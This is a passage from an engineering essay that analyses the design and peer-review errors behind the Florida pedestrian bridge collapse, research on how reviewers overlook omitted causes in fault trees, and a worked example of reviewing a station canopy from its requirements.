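A truss is a frame of bars arranged in triangles so that each bar mainly carries a push (compression) or a pull (tension) along its length. Most truss bridges are steel, because concrete resists only about a tenth as much tension as compression. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, chose concrete and relied on *post-tensioning*, in which workers stretch steel rods and cables inside the hardened concrete to squeeze it and offset the tension.

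The bridge had a single truss, whereas most truss bridges have two side by side. Its one row of slanting and upright members ran down the middle, joining a wide deck to a narrower canopy above. If one member or joint failed, the load had no other path to the ground. The NTSB found no other bridge of similar design. A tall mast with ten steel pipes would have made it look like a cable-stayed bridge, but the pipes were meant to limit vibration and would not have held up the deck.

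The main span was 174 feet (53 m) long and weighed 950 US tons. The contractor cast it beside the road and moved it onto its supports on 10 March. At the north end, the last diagonal, member 11, met the deck at 32° beside the last vertical, member 12. Engineers call this connection joint 11/12.

### What kept the joint from sliding

Workers cast the deck first, let it harden, and then cast the members on top. The surface between old and new concrete is a *cold joint*. Member 11 pressed down on this surface and also pushed along it, towards the end of the bridge. The resistance to that kind of sliding is called *interface shear*. It comes from friction, from steel bars that cross the surface and tie the two pieces together, and from any natural bond between them. The AASHTO bridge code calculates it as

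V = φ [c A + μ (A_s f_y + P)]

Here c is the strength of the bond, A the area of the surface, μ the friction factor, A_s the area of the steel bars, f_y their yield strength and P the permanent force clamping the surfaces together. φ is a reduction for uncertainty. FIGG used a φ of 0.9 and a μ of 1.0, and ignored the bond. Its steel bars contributed 288 kips. (A kip is 1,000 pounds of force, or 4.45 kN.)

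Member 11 is inclined at 32° to the horizontal, so a force N in it produces a downward clamping force of N sin 32° and a sideways push of N cos 32°, which is 1.6 times as large. With a friction factor of 1.0, the friction from this clamping is always less than the push. The steel bars have to resist the rest, which grows with the load.

### The designer's four models

FIGG used two commercial programs, LARSA and LUSAS, to represent the bridge at different stages:

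| Model | What it represented | Push on joint 11/12 (kips) |
|---|---|---|
| LARSA, two-dimensional | Completed bridge with both spans | 1,990 |
| LARSA, two-dimensional | Main span during transport | Not used for the joint |
| LUSAS, three-dimensional | Main span resting on its two supports | No more than 978 |
| LUSAS, three-dimensional | Main span fixed at the north end, to imitate the completed bridge | 978 |

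These forces include the code's load factors. FIGG compared the two LUSAS results, took the larger, and designed the joint for 978 kips. It left the 1,990-kip result out of the comparison and gave no reason that the NTSB could find.

One possible reason is that in the completed bridge, the mast's base and the second span would have taken much of the push, so the joint would not have had to resist it by friction and steel alone. But this doesn't explain the gap between the models, because the last LUSAS model was meant to imitate the same completed bridge and should have given a similar result. The second span also had not been built by March 2018.

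The gap was even larger at the top of member 11, where FIGG designed for 133 kips but its model of the completed bridge gave 2,077 kips.

The calculation sheet for joint 11/12 is also inconsistent. FIGG took the sideways push of 978 kips from LUSAS but the clamping force of 1,233 kips from the LARSA model of the completed bridge. A member at 32° that presses down with 1,233 kips must push sideways with about 1,990 kips, which is what that LARSA model gave. FIGG had therefore combined the larger model's clamping force, which helps the joint resist sliding, with the smaller model's sideways push, which causes sliding. A reviewer could have found this with a hand calculation, using the forces on the sheet and the member's angle from a drawing.

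The span's weight gives another rough check. It weighed 1,900 kips, so each end carried about 950. If only two thirds of that came down through member 11 and the rest went straight into the support, the sideways push would be about 1,020 kips, or 1,280 with the code's factor of 1.25 on dead load. Both figures exceed 978 kips, even with no pedestrians on the bridge.

### The federal check

After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the main span as it stood that day, using four different programs:

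| Type of model | Push on joint 11/12 (kips) |
|---|---|
| Two-dimensional, beam elements | 1,835 |
| Two-dimensional, beam elements | 1,846 |
| Two-dimensional, truss elements | 1,806 |
| Three-dimensional, solid elements | 1,816 |

The highest and lowest results differ by about 2%, although a truss element is essentially a line that carries force along its length and a solid model divides the whole body into small blocks. The choice of program and element type therefore had very little effect on this force. FIGG's own models differed by a factor of two, and a reviewer who spent the available time refining their mesh would probably have missed the cause.

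The four results agreed less closely in some places. They ranged from 1,254 to 1,504 kips at the top of member 11 and differed severalfold where the forces were small. The engineers' agreement shows that the push on joint 11/12 was easy to calculate, but it does little to test any assumption they shared, because they worked from the same drawings and knew which joint had failed.

FIGG's 978 is 46% below the average of the four. The shortfall in the walls of Sleipner A was almost the same, but investigators traced that one to the mesh. The bridge's investigators could not identify the exact source of FIGG's shortfall, because its calculations gave the least detail on the stage at which the bridge collapsed. A wrong support, a missing load or a mistake in extracting the force from the results could each explain it. FIGG's use of three-dimensional elements is not enough to explain it, since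 one of the federal models used them too. Without knowing the source, nobody can say whether the low figure came from a modelling error or a numerical one.

### Too much credit for clamping

FIGG also overestimated how much force the joint could resist. The bridge's own weight pressed the joint's surfaces together, so the clamping calculation should have treated it as a favourable load and used the low load factor.

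FIGG applied the high factor, multiplying the 1,382 kips from the structure's weight by 1.25. It calculated the clamping force from a total of 2,341 kips in member 11, which also included 350 kips from a crowd of pedestrians and 156 from temperature changes. The code allows only permanent forces in this calculation, since the crowd may be absent when the clamping is needed. Together, pedestrians and temperature supplied about 270 of the 1,233 kips of clamping.

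The Federal Highway Administration strongly recommends a factor of 0.90 on weight that helps in this way, though it used 1.0 in its own check and acknowledges that the code's rule for interface shear doesn't explicitly require 0.90. The code elsewhere requires designers to investigate the minimum factor when a permanent load adds to resistance, and no interpretation of the code supports using 1.25.

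The effect of each error on the margin is easy to separate, taking 1,826 kips as the average federal demand:

| Demand used | Capacity used | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| FIGG, 978 kips | FIGG, 1,369 kips | 0.40 |
| FIGG, 978 kips | Federal, 1,130 kips | 0.16 |
| Federal, 1,826 kips | FIGG, 1,369 kips | −0.25 |
| Federal, 1,826 kips | Federal, 1,130 kips | −0.38 |

On these figures, the demand error alone was enough to make an inadequate joint pass the check, but the capacity error alone was not. However, the federal capacity is generous, because it uses a factor of 1.0 and includes clamping from two temporary rods in member 11, which FIGG's plans required the contractor to slacken once the span was in place. Taking only the structure's weight from FIGG's LARSA model, with a factor of 0.90, gives a clamping force of 655 kips and a capacity of about 850 kips. This is less than FIGG's own demand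 of 978 kips, so the joint would have failed the check even with the demand underestimated by half.

FIGG also mistakenly treated the bridge as having more than one load path, which let it use a redundancy factor of 1.00 where the federal engineers thought at least 1.05 was necessary. The NTSB says that the extra 5% would not have prevented the collapse. By the federal calculation, the joint needed 13 square inches of steel across it beyond the 4.8 that FIGG had provided.

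The code check doesn't always predict which joint will break. The demand on joint 1/2, at the south end of the span, was about 2.2 times its calculated capacity, compared with 1.6 times at joint 11/12. Joint 1/2 cracked but held. The NTSB attributes this to the much thicker concrete around it, which added strength that the formula doesn't include.

### The peer review

Florida's transportation department required an independent review because the design was unusual. In such a review, the reviewer has to verify the design independently, with different programs and methods. The department's manual states that the review "is not simply a check" of the designer's plans and calculations.

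FIGG first planned to give the job to another of its offices, but the state insisted on a separate firm. Louis Berger, an engineering company, offered to do it for $110,000 in ten weeks. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

The reviewing firm built its own finite element model, in a different program from FIGG's. It modelled only the finished bridge, although the codes that applied to the job required the reviewer to consider the construction stages too. It also treated the bridge as a single structure and looked at the forces in the members without checking the joints between them. The engineer who did the review told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that he and the designer had not agreed a budget or time for it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope in the contract.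 According to the construction trade magazine ENR, FIGG never authorised anything less than a full review.

The missing step would have taken little work compared with building the model. A reviewer who has the force in member 11 can multiply it by the cosine of 32° to get the push on the joint, then compare the result with the designer's 978 kips. The joint's final margin needed to be checked at a different stage, but FIGG's own model of the finished bridge had given twice the design force. A similar result from an independent program would have been hard to dismiss.

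Louis Berger nevertheless signed letters certifying that it had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. The state's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified to review complex concrete bridges. The department had turned down the firm's application for that category in 2013, and neither FIGG nor the department checked the approval letter. The NTSB also blames the state's manual, which didn't specifically require reviewers to check every joint, and concludes that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse.

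In September 2016 the state's engineers recommended adding thicker, sloping concrete blocks where the truss members met the deck and canopy at the ends of the span. FIGG replied that its analysis showed no need for them and that pedestrians might trip over them. FIGG was using its analysis to reject a suggestion that might have led someone to question that analysis, and the state did not pursue the matter.

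### Cracks that contradicted the calculation

On 24 February, workers removed the temporary supports under the main span, and it carried its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud noise and found a crack at the foot of member 11. According to FIGG's calculation, the joint had a margin of 0.40 over a load that included a crowd and extra weight for safety, so it should have carried the bare structure easily. Removing the supports tested the joint, and the crack contradicted the model in the same place where the hand calculations do.

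The damage grew after the contractor set the span on its supports on 10 March and loosened the two rods in member 11. The largest cracks eventually reached more than 40 times the 0.4 mm width that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. The inspection firm and the contractor sent FIGG photographs and asked for its assessment. FIGG replied twice on 13 March that the cracks were not a safety issue, and recommended tightening the rods again because the cracks had been smaller while the rods were tight.

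On 15 March the joint gave way just after a crew had finished tightening the two rods, each to a planned 280 kips. If both rods act fully on the joint, they add 295 kips of clamping and 476 kips of sideways push. With a friction factor of 1.0, this reduces the joint's margin against sliding by 181 kips. The upper rod probably had less effect than this calculation suggests, because its lower end was anchored in concrete that was already breaking loose.

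By the same arithmetic, slackening the rods should have relieved the joint, but the cracks got worse. The NTSB explains that the cracked surface lost clamping while the weight of the bridge kept pushing on it. This is plausible, and it means that the simple friction formula no longer described the damaged joint well. FIGG based its plan on a real observation, but wrongly assumed that the damage would reverse if the load did. The steel had probably yielded, and the concrete had already moved.

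No independent engineer checked the plan. The inspection firm, Bolton, Perez and Associates, says someone at a meeting that morning asked for a peer review of the repairs before the work went ahead. The road stayed open, and the NTSB faults all the main parties for not closing it.

### The designer's reply

FIGG told investigators that tightening the rods only returned the span to its "pre-existing condition" and was not a change to the design, so it needed no peer review. The NTSB disagreed because the span now rested on different supports from those in the casting yard, the cracks were much larger, and the top of the joint had shifted north.

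FIGG also argued that the bridge was redundant because it had many separate rods and cables. The NTSB accepted that each member had internal redundancy, but a spare cable in the deck cannot hold up a truss that has lost its only end diagonal. FIGG and Louis Berger declined to comment to ENR when the final report came out.

FIGG's argument about the unroughened joint is harder to dismiss. Rough concrete grips better than smooth concrete, and the state's standard specification requires contractors to roughen a hardened surface before casting against it. The contractor had not roughened the surface under members 11 and 12, and part of the break ran along it. But FIGG's drawings specified quarter-inch ridges at some other joints and had no such note for the truss joints, although the calculation assumed a rough surface there.

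The NTSB answers that even a roughened joint would have lacked the capacity the design needed, and that the bridge "could have failed" anyway. The code's values support the first point. Even with a rough surface and full credit for the bond, the capacity is only about 1,320 kips, far below the demand of 1,826 kips. Roughness still has a large effect. If the bond is ignored, the code's friction factor of 0.6 for an unroughened surface lowers the federal capacity from 1,130 to about 680 kips.

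The design check includes safety factors, but the real bridge carried only its actual load, so failing the check does not prove that a roughened joint would have broken that afternoon. Without those factors, the federal clamping force of 967 kips implies a sideways push of about 1,560 kips with the rods tight. The code's formula gives a rough, uncracked surface a resistance of about 1,470 kips. This is only 6% less than the push, and the formula is not accurate enough to show that such a joint would have failed. Roughening might have kept the bridge up that day, but the design would still have fallen well short of the code.

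## Why a reader of the supplied model misses what is not in it

The firm that reviewed the Florida bridge built its own model in a different program but left out the construction stages and the joints. A reviewer who only reads the designer's model has even less chance of finding what is missing, because the usual checks compare one part of that model with another and so don't reveal a load that was left out.

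### What the internal checks compare

Take again the column that the wind can either press down, for a total of 230 kN of compression, or lift, with 20 kN of tension at the base. Suppose it can carry 300 kN in compression but has no anchor, so its lowest margin is −1. If someone deletes the lifting wind from the file, the usual checks come out like this:

| Check | What it compares | Result without the lifting wind |
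|---|---|---|
| Mesh refinement | The same load on two meshes | 230 kN on both |
| Force balance | Reaction with applied load | 230 kN and 230 kN |
| Units | Each entry with the others | Consistent |
| Solver log | The solution with the equations | No warnings |
| Lowest margin | Capacity with the largest listed demand | 300/230 − 1 = 0.30 |

All of these results are correct for the loads that remain. The program solves each combination separately, with the same stiffness matrix:

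K u₁ = f₁

K u₂ = f₂

K u₃ = f₃

If f₃ is the uplift load, deleting it removes its solution u₃ but leaves the stiffness matrix K and the other two solutions unchanged. A check that uses only what remains therefore gives the same result as before. The same is true of a nonlinear model, unless one load combination starts from the deformed shape left by another.

The effect on the reported margin goes in only one direction. That margin is the lowest in the list,

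margin = min(m₁, m₂, m₃)

and taking a number out of a list can't make its minimum smaller. Omitting a whole load case therefore leaves the reported margin unchanged or raises it, here from −1 to 0.30. A wrong value can err either way, and if it makes a sound design fail, somebody will probably look into it before paying for more steel. An omitted load case never prompts that kind of enquiry. (A load missing from within a case can have either effect. Without the column's dead weight, the uplift would come out at 110 kN instead of 20.)

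Software catches only some omissions. If the analyst forgets the supports, the structure can move freely, the equations have no unique solution, and the solver stops or gives a warning. A missing stiffness value also stops the run. But leaving out a load such as wind causes no error, because the solver treats the missing load as zero, which is a valid input.

### Wrong entries and missing entries

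A reviewer can find wrong entries by comparing each entry in the file with its source, such as the pump's mass with the data sheet or the yield strength with the test certificate. A wrong value shows up as a mismatch, and if the file has fifty entries, the check is finished after fifty comparisons. A missing load has no entry to check, so the reviewer has to think of it first. The file also doesn't show how many other loads are missing.

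An engineer may notice some omissions from the entries around them, such as when a table lists wind pressing down on a column but no wind lifting it. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, surveys psychological research for people who assess the safety of engineered products. He expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding errors in a design, because they probably look for cues, which people are good at using. He considers omissions harder to find, and a more systematic analysis may not help, because an omission can undermine its assumptions.

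Nothing in the model file indicated the hot pipe at the pump bracket. A file whose only load is the pump's weight looks like a finished model of a simple bracket.

### The car that fails to start

Psychologists have measured how well people allow for what a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a fault tree for a car that won't start. A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems".

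*Facts vs. Fears*, a later paper by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the instructions and figures. The researchers asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. They warned the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

The 93 students who saw the full tree gave these average shares:

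| Branch | Share of starting failures |
|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% |
| Starting system | 19.5% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% |
| Engine | 7.6% |
| Mischief | 5.1% |
| All other problems | 7.8% |

Another 29 students saw a tree that omitted the starting system, ignition system and mischief. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen to 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%, but the students gave it 14.0%.

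That is close to the answer someone would give if they had completely forgotten the missing branches. They would scale up the four remaining shares to total 100%, which gives "all other problems" 7.8/61.1 = 12.8%. The same scaling gives the battery 43.2%, exactly the share these students gave it.

A third group of 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel system and engine. The researchers then repeated the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and 16 a shortened one. The results for "all other problems" were:

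| Group | Branches removed | Share if forgotten completely | Share given | Share if fully allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive as lay persons", which seems a little harsh. The mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to allow fully for the missing branches, while the students who saw the same tree made only 4% of it. The mechanics' figure is rough because there were so few of them, and they still gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had.

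The shares in the last column come from other people's estimates for the full tree, not from repair records. The mechanics attributed 41% of failures to the battery and the students attributed 26%, so at least one group was wrong. The experiment therefore measures how much people's answers depend on the list in front of them, but it can't show how far those answers are from the truth.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason at all. This result may be more worrying for a reviewer, who has to decide whether the structure is safe as well as whether the list of load cases is complete. A short list could make the structure seem less likely to fail.

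Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch of a fault tree more important when it was presented as two branches, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. By analogy, a table that lists downward wind from eight directions might make wind look thoroughly covered, although none of the eight cases lifts the column.

### Why people neglect what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why readers overlook causes that have been removed from a fault tree. The first is *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, since a label like "all other problems" brings few to mind. The second is ambiguity. A corroded cable, for instance, could count as a battery fault or a starting fault, so a reader may put a removed cause under a branch that is still there.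 The third is credibility, meaning readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, the researchers varied the credibility of a cover story and observed which causes people came up with and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity made the problem worse wherever a tree's designers could not remove that ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the neglect, although the participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

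*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes a further cause. People seem to start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. If that were the whole explanation, the experiments would have little bearing on engineering review, because a reviewer doesn't divide 100% among the load cases.

That explanation alone doesn't account for the car results. Equal shares among four branches would give "all other problems" 25%, while the right share was at least 44%. Readers who knew the right share but drifted towards equality would have answered between those two figures. All three groups answered below 25%, so they must also have neglected some of what was missing.

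The wording of the question doesn't explain the neglect either. Strigini describes a more optimistic school of psychologists, who argue that people reason well about counts and that many apparent fallacies come from asking them for the probability of a single event. But the car study asked for counts out of 100 and still found the neglect.

A replication with managers in 1988 found that listing more causes helped. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) suggests that this depends on who does the listing. In one experiment, people who had to come up with more causes found the task harder than those who had to come up with fewer, and then gave "all other problems" a smaller share. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that not much was missing.

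Further experiments found this reaction in people who knew relatively little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. So a long list should help a reviewer who knows the type of structure, but a beginner who struggles to think of a sixth load may conclude that there are only five.

### How far this applies to simulation review

In some ways, the experiments made missing causes harder to notice than they would be in a real review. The participants estimated shares from a diagram, with no drawings or site to inspect, and nobody asked them to look for what was missing. A reviewer can read the owner's correspondence or telephone the pipe contractor.

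In other ways, the participants' task was easier than a reviewer's. The tree had a line for all other causes, and the instructions warned that the named branches were probably incomplete, whereas load tables seldom have a row for omitted loads. The participants only had to recognize that something was missing, while a reviewer has to name it. They were also working on a familiar problem, a car that won't start, but few engineers have seen a column lift off its base.

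The studies are therefore good evidence that an incomplete list draws attention away from what it omits. A reviewer can't use them to estimate what share of the missing load cases they will find.

An experiment with software engineers is closer to review work. The engineers believed they found more bugs by testing a program than by inspecting it, but according to Strigini, they had found more by inspection, as recorded in the experimental log. Rerunning a supplied model resembles testing, so the result is a reason to read the model as well. But the overall bug count doesn't show how well either method finds missing features. The engineers also misjudged which of their own checks worked, and this finding probably applies best to model review.

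### The experienced engineer's own list

An engineer with thirty years of experience might object that they don't start from the designer's table, because they already know what acts on a column and notice when the wind uplift is missing.

Some evidence supports this. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that the bias it studied shrank with knowledge, although leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. The mechanics also did better than the students.

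According to Strigini, an expert who judges a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees for similar problems, and with what was typically missing from the incomplete ones. This should work well for an ordinary steel frame if the reviewer has seen a hundred of them and knows where the earlier ones went wrong.

A reviewer's expert judgment is less reliable if the reviewer never learned about past mistakes. Strigini says that acquiring this kind of expertise requires, among other things, feedback and enough similar problems to learn from. Structural reviewers get little feedback on missing loads. If the design wind comes about once in 700 years, a building has a 93% chance of not meeting it in its first 50 years. A reviewer who approved the column without an anchor would probably retire without hearing of a problem, and might remember the job as a success.

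Experience can also limit what people imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite flood plain research by Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers thought they should worry about. An engineer who last thought about ship collisions when the Key Bridge opened would have pictured a much smaller ship than the *Dali*.

Some omissions fall between the specialists' separate lists. Slovic and colleagues give two examples:

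- The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.
- At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, because the cables that controlled the plant's separate safety systems ran too close together.

A cargo compartment expert and a flight controls expert could each have had a complete list for their own system without covering the first case. The pump bracket's pipe is a similar but smaller problem, because the pipe belonged to another contractor.

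Slovic and colleagues chose these cases after the event, so they don't show how often experts miss such things. The cases also look easier to foresee now than they were at the time, which Strigini calls hindsight bias. The same caution applies to Citicorp Center and the Key Bridge, because accounts of both now name the missing load case.

A reviewer's confidence that the list is complete isn't strong evidence either. In a 1976 study, described by Slovic and colleagues and by Strigini, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, this would have had a 1 in 128 chance of happening. Engineers who share methods tend to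 be wrong on the same problems, which makes the result less surprising but doesn't make their agreement more reliable.

### Time, presentation and scope

Even a good mental list helps only if the reviewer has time to use it. Tracing entries and refining the mesh produce reportable results, and on a large model they can fill all the hours available. Thinking about missing loads has no clear stopping point and may produce nothing to report. Reviewers are therefore likely to drop it first when time runs short, although this is an inference from how the work is organised, not a measured effect.

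Credibility explained none of the neglect in Russo and Kolzow's experiment, so their results don't support the idea that a polished report makes readers less careful. A plain, honest table with a load case missing could mislead just as much. A long report may still do harm by giving the reviewer more entries to check.

The order in which a reviewer reads the material probably matters more than how polished the model is. Strigini describes a plant operator who misjudges an emergency at the start and then explains away new evidence, for example by assuming that the sensors are faulty. The correct diagnosis may have to come from someone who didn't make the first one, such as an operator on the next shift. A reviewer who starts with the designer's model similarly adopts the designer's view of the problem, and may then correct the model's details without questioning what it covers.

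When the designer also writes the scope of the review, a load missing from the model can be missing from the scope too. If the designer forgot wind uplift and asks the reviewer to confirm the column's strength under the listed combinations, the reviewer can do everything in the contract, get every number right and still approve a column with no anchor. Like the shortened fault tree, this scope omits a possible cause of failure, but it also lacks a line for all other problems.

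## Reviewing from the requirements

To avoid adopting the designer's view of the problem, a requirements-side review takes the work in a different order:

1. Before opening the model, write down the configurations, loads, supports, materials, failure modes and physical effects that the requirement implies.
2. Compare that list with the model and ask for a reason at every difference.
3. Trace each high-leverage value to a test, a standard or a drawing.
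4. Run bounding cases, with the uncertain inputs at both ends of their ranges.
5. Check the totals by hand.
6. Where the stakes justify it, build an independent model from the requirement.
7. Compare the result with a physical test.

### A canopy over a station platform

Suppose a railway company wants a canopy 60 m long that keeps passengers dry for 50 years. A two-storey station building stands behind part of it, and some trains pass the platform without stopping. The drawings show ten steel columns, 6 m apart, in a single row at the back. Each has a 4 m arm that reaches towards the track. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

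The reviewer reads the brief, the site plan and the drawings, leaves the model closed, and writes a list:

- **Configurations:** half built while passengers use the platform; finished; a train standing alongside; roof panels off for repair; one column knocked out by a service vehicle.
- **Loads:** weight, snow, wind in both directions, pressure from passing trains, temperature, people on the roof.
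- **Supports:** column bases on foundations that can turn slightly.
- **Materials:** the grade of the steel, the anchor bolts, the concrete they sit in.
- **Failure modes:** yielding, buckling, anchors pulling out, cracks at welds, panels blowing off, the roof edge touching a train.
- **Physical effects:** air flowing under an open roof, snow drifting against a wall.

Most of these come from the brief. The taller building implies drifting snow, the trains that don't stop imply repeated pressure pulses, and the 50 years mean that someone has to count those pulses. Others come from the code, or from telephoning the people who run the trains and clean the gutters. For a structure of this size, the list might take half a day. (All the times given here are rough estimates.) It can reveal that a load is missing altogether, which the later steps often can't. It will still lack any load that isn't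 in the brief or the code and that nobody mentions on the telephone.

The reviewer should date the list and leave the original unchanged after opening the model, so that any later additions remain recognizable as things the reviewer hadn't thought of beforehand.

### Comparing the list with the model

A pressure of q kilopascals on the roof loads a strip 6 m wide on each arm, which produces a bending moment at the column of

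M = 6q × 4²/2 = 48q kN·m

The supplied model includes the roof's weight (0.5 kPa), an even layer of snow (0.6 kPa) and wind pressing down (0.25 kPa). With the Eurocode factors, and a reduced factor of 0.9 on the wind because it only accompanies the snow, the moment is

1.35 × 24 + 1.5 × 28.8 + 0.9 × 12 = 86.4 kN·m

The arm yields at 110 kN·m, so the report gives a margin of 0.27. Set against the reviewer's list, the model looks like this:

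| Expected item | In the supplied model | Gap | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the roof | 0.5 kPa, as on the drawings | None | None |
| Snow | Even layer | Drift against the station building | Arm: 0.27 to −0.15 |
| Wind | Pressing down | Wind lifting the roof | Front anchor bolts: unchecked to −0.62 |
| Passing trains | Nothing | Repeated pressure pulses | Weld at the column: unchecked to −0.18 |
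| Foundations | Rigid | They can turn | None on strength; the edge moves 21 mm towards the trains |
| Temperature | Nothing | 22 mm of expansion | None, because the drawings show sliding joints |
| Loss of a column | Nothing | The whole configuration | Unknown until somebody runs it |

Wind that gets under the roof lifts it with 1.0 kPa, or 24 kN on each arm. With a factor of 1.5 on the wind and 1.0 on the 12 kN of weight, the net pull is 24 kN upwards, centred 2 m in front of the column. The two rows of anchor bolts are 0.4 m apart, so the front row has to hold

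24 × (2 + 0.2)/0.4 = 132 kN

In every load case in the supplied model, the arm tips forward and pulls on the back row. The designer therefore put large bolts at the back and two small ones at the front, which together can hold 50 kN. The arm is more than strong enough under uplift, so a stress plot of the steel would show no problem.

The drift load is 2.4 kPa at the wall and tapers to 0.6 kPa at the free edge. It doubles the moment from snow and brings the total to 129.6 kN·m. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the country, because some national versions of the Eurocode treat a heavy drift as an accidental load and set the load factors to 1.0. The moment is then 81.6 kN·m, less than in the ordinary snow case, so the gap disappears.

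Each passing train makes the pressure under the roof vary by 0.3 kPa, which changes the stress at the weld by 36 MPa. The poorest welded details can withstand a stress range of 36 MPa for two million cycles. With 200 trains a day, the weld goes through 3.65 million cycles in 50 years, and the cube rule for fatigue reduces its permitted stress range to 29.5 MPa, below the 36 MPa that each train causes.

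The reviewer asks the designer to explain any difference between the list and the model before calling it an error. The sliding joints justify leaving out temperature, but the program's default settings would not. Common practice for canopies would justify it only if a code or a calculation supported it. A reviewer who accepts a plausible excuse without evidence loses the benefit of the list. This step takes about a day for the canopy, most of it spent waiting for answers.

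The comparison can also show that the reviewer's list was too short. Suppose the designer included the weight of a departure board that the reviewer forgot. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many items both people missed. If the designer has 12 relevant items, the reviewer has 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

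12 × 15/10 = 18

Between them they have found 17, so there is probably at least one more. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent and that every item is equally easy to think of. Neither assumption holds for two engineers with similar training, and each error makes the estimate too low. An estimate of 18 is therefore a reason to keep looking, and even an estimate of 17 wouldn't prove that the list is complete.

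### Tracing values and testing the extremes

Tracing every assumption to its source would take too long, so the reviewer starts with those that affect the margin most. For the canopy, these are the uplift pressure, the snowdrift depth, the strength of the front bolts and the train speed. The reviewer should be able to trace the pressure to a table in the wind code, the drift depth to the snow code and the building's height, and the bolt strength to a drawing and a delivery note.

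The owner of the line should supply the train speed. Suppose the designer includes the train pulses but uses 160 km/h, the highest speed in today's timetable, when the owner plans to run trains at 200 km/h. The pressure rises roughly with the square of the speed, so the stress range at the weld grows from 36 to 56 MPa and the weld's life shrinks by a factor of 3.8. A better weld detail, rated at 71 MPa for two million cycles, would just pass.

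Tracing catches numbers that are out of date, misread or made up, but not a number copied correctly from the wrong table. Tracing a value takes between a few minutes and an hour if its source document exists. Otherwise, somebody may have to test the steel or dig beside a foundation, which can take weeks.

Bounding cases cover inputs that can't be determined precisely. A train standing at the platform partly blocks the space under the canopy, so wind entering from the open side pushes harder on the underside of the roof. If this raises the uplift from 1.0 to 1.4 kPa, the pull on the front bolts rises by 60%, from 132 to 211 kN. If the designer had replaced the small bolts with ones that hold 150 kN, their margin would be 0.14 without a train at the platform and −0.29 with one.

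The foundations also need two runs, one rigid and one with the lowest stiffness the ground survey allows. If a base has a rotational stiffness of 10,000 kN·m per radian, the weight and snow rotate it by about 0.005 radians. The roof edge, 4 m up and 4 m out, then drops 21 mm and moves 21 mm towards the track. The bending moments don't change, so only a reviewer with "the roof edge touching a train" on the list would check this movement.

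Once the model runs, each extra case takes minutes to compute and perhaps an hour to read. Bounding cases cover only the inputs someone chose to vary, and a range that is too narrow gives unwarranted confidence in the result.

### Totals by hand

The roof covers 240 m², so the reactions should add up to 120 kN under its own weight, 144 kN under even snow, and 240 kN in the opposite direction under wind uplift. Checking these totals takes five minutes with a calculator and catches a load that is in the wrong units, applied to only half the roof, or entered twice.

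The reviewer should calculate the totals from the list, not from the loads in the file. One set of reactions should add up to a net upward pull of 120 kN before any factors, because the wind lifts the roof with a force of twice its weight. If the columns don't pull the roof down in any of the supplied results, the uplift case is missing.

A correct total doesn't show that the load is in the right place. If the analyst enters the drift backwards, with the deep end at the free edge, the total stays the same but the snow moment is 50% too high. Calculating the moment about the column line by hand catches this and takes only a few more minutes.

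### How independent a second model is

A second model is the most expensive desk check. For the canopy it might take an engineer three to five days, and for a large bridge several months. Its value depends on what the engineer who builds it is given:

| What the reviewer does | What the reviewer still shares with the designer | Would it reveal the missing uplift? |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the supplied file | Everything except the computer | No |
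| Enters the same load cases in another program | The load cases, and usually the supports | No |
| Builds a model from design criteria agreed with the designer | The criteria | Only if the reviewer questions them |
| Writes a list from the requirement, then builds a model | The requirement, the codes and much of their training | Probably |

Entering the same load cases in another program catches some errors, such as a mistyped dimension, a software fault or a force read from the wrong place in the results. But with the canopy's original load cases, both programs would give 86.4 kN·m for the arm and no tension in the front bolts. The reviewer would have spent several days on the check, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

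The chance that an omission survives the review is

P(both miss it) = P(designer misses it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the designer did)

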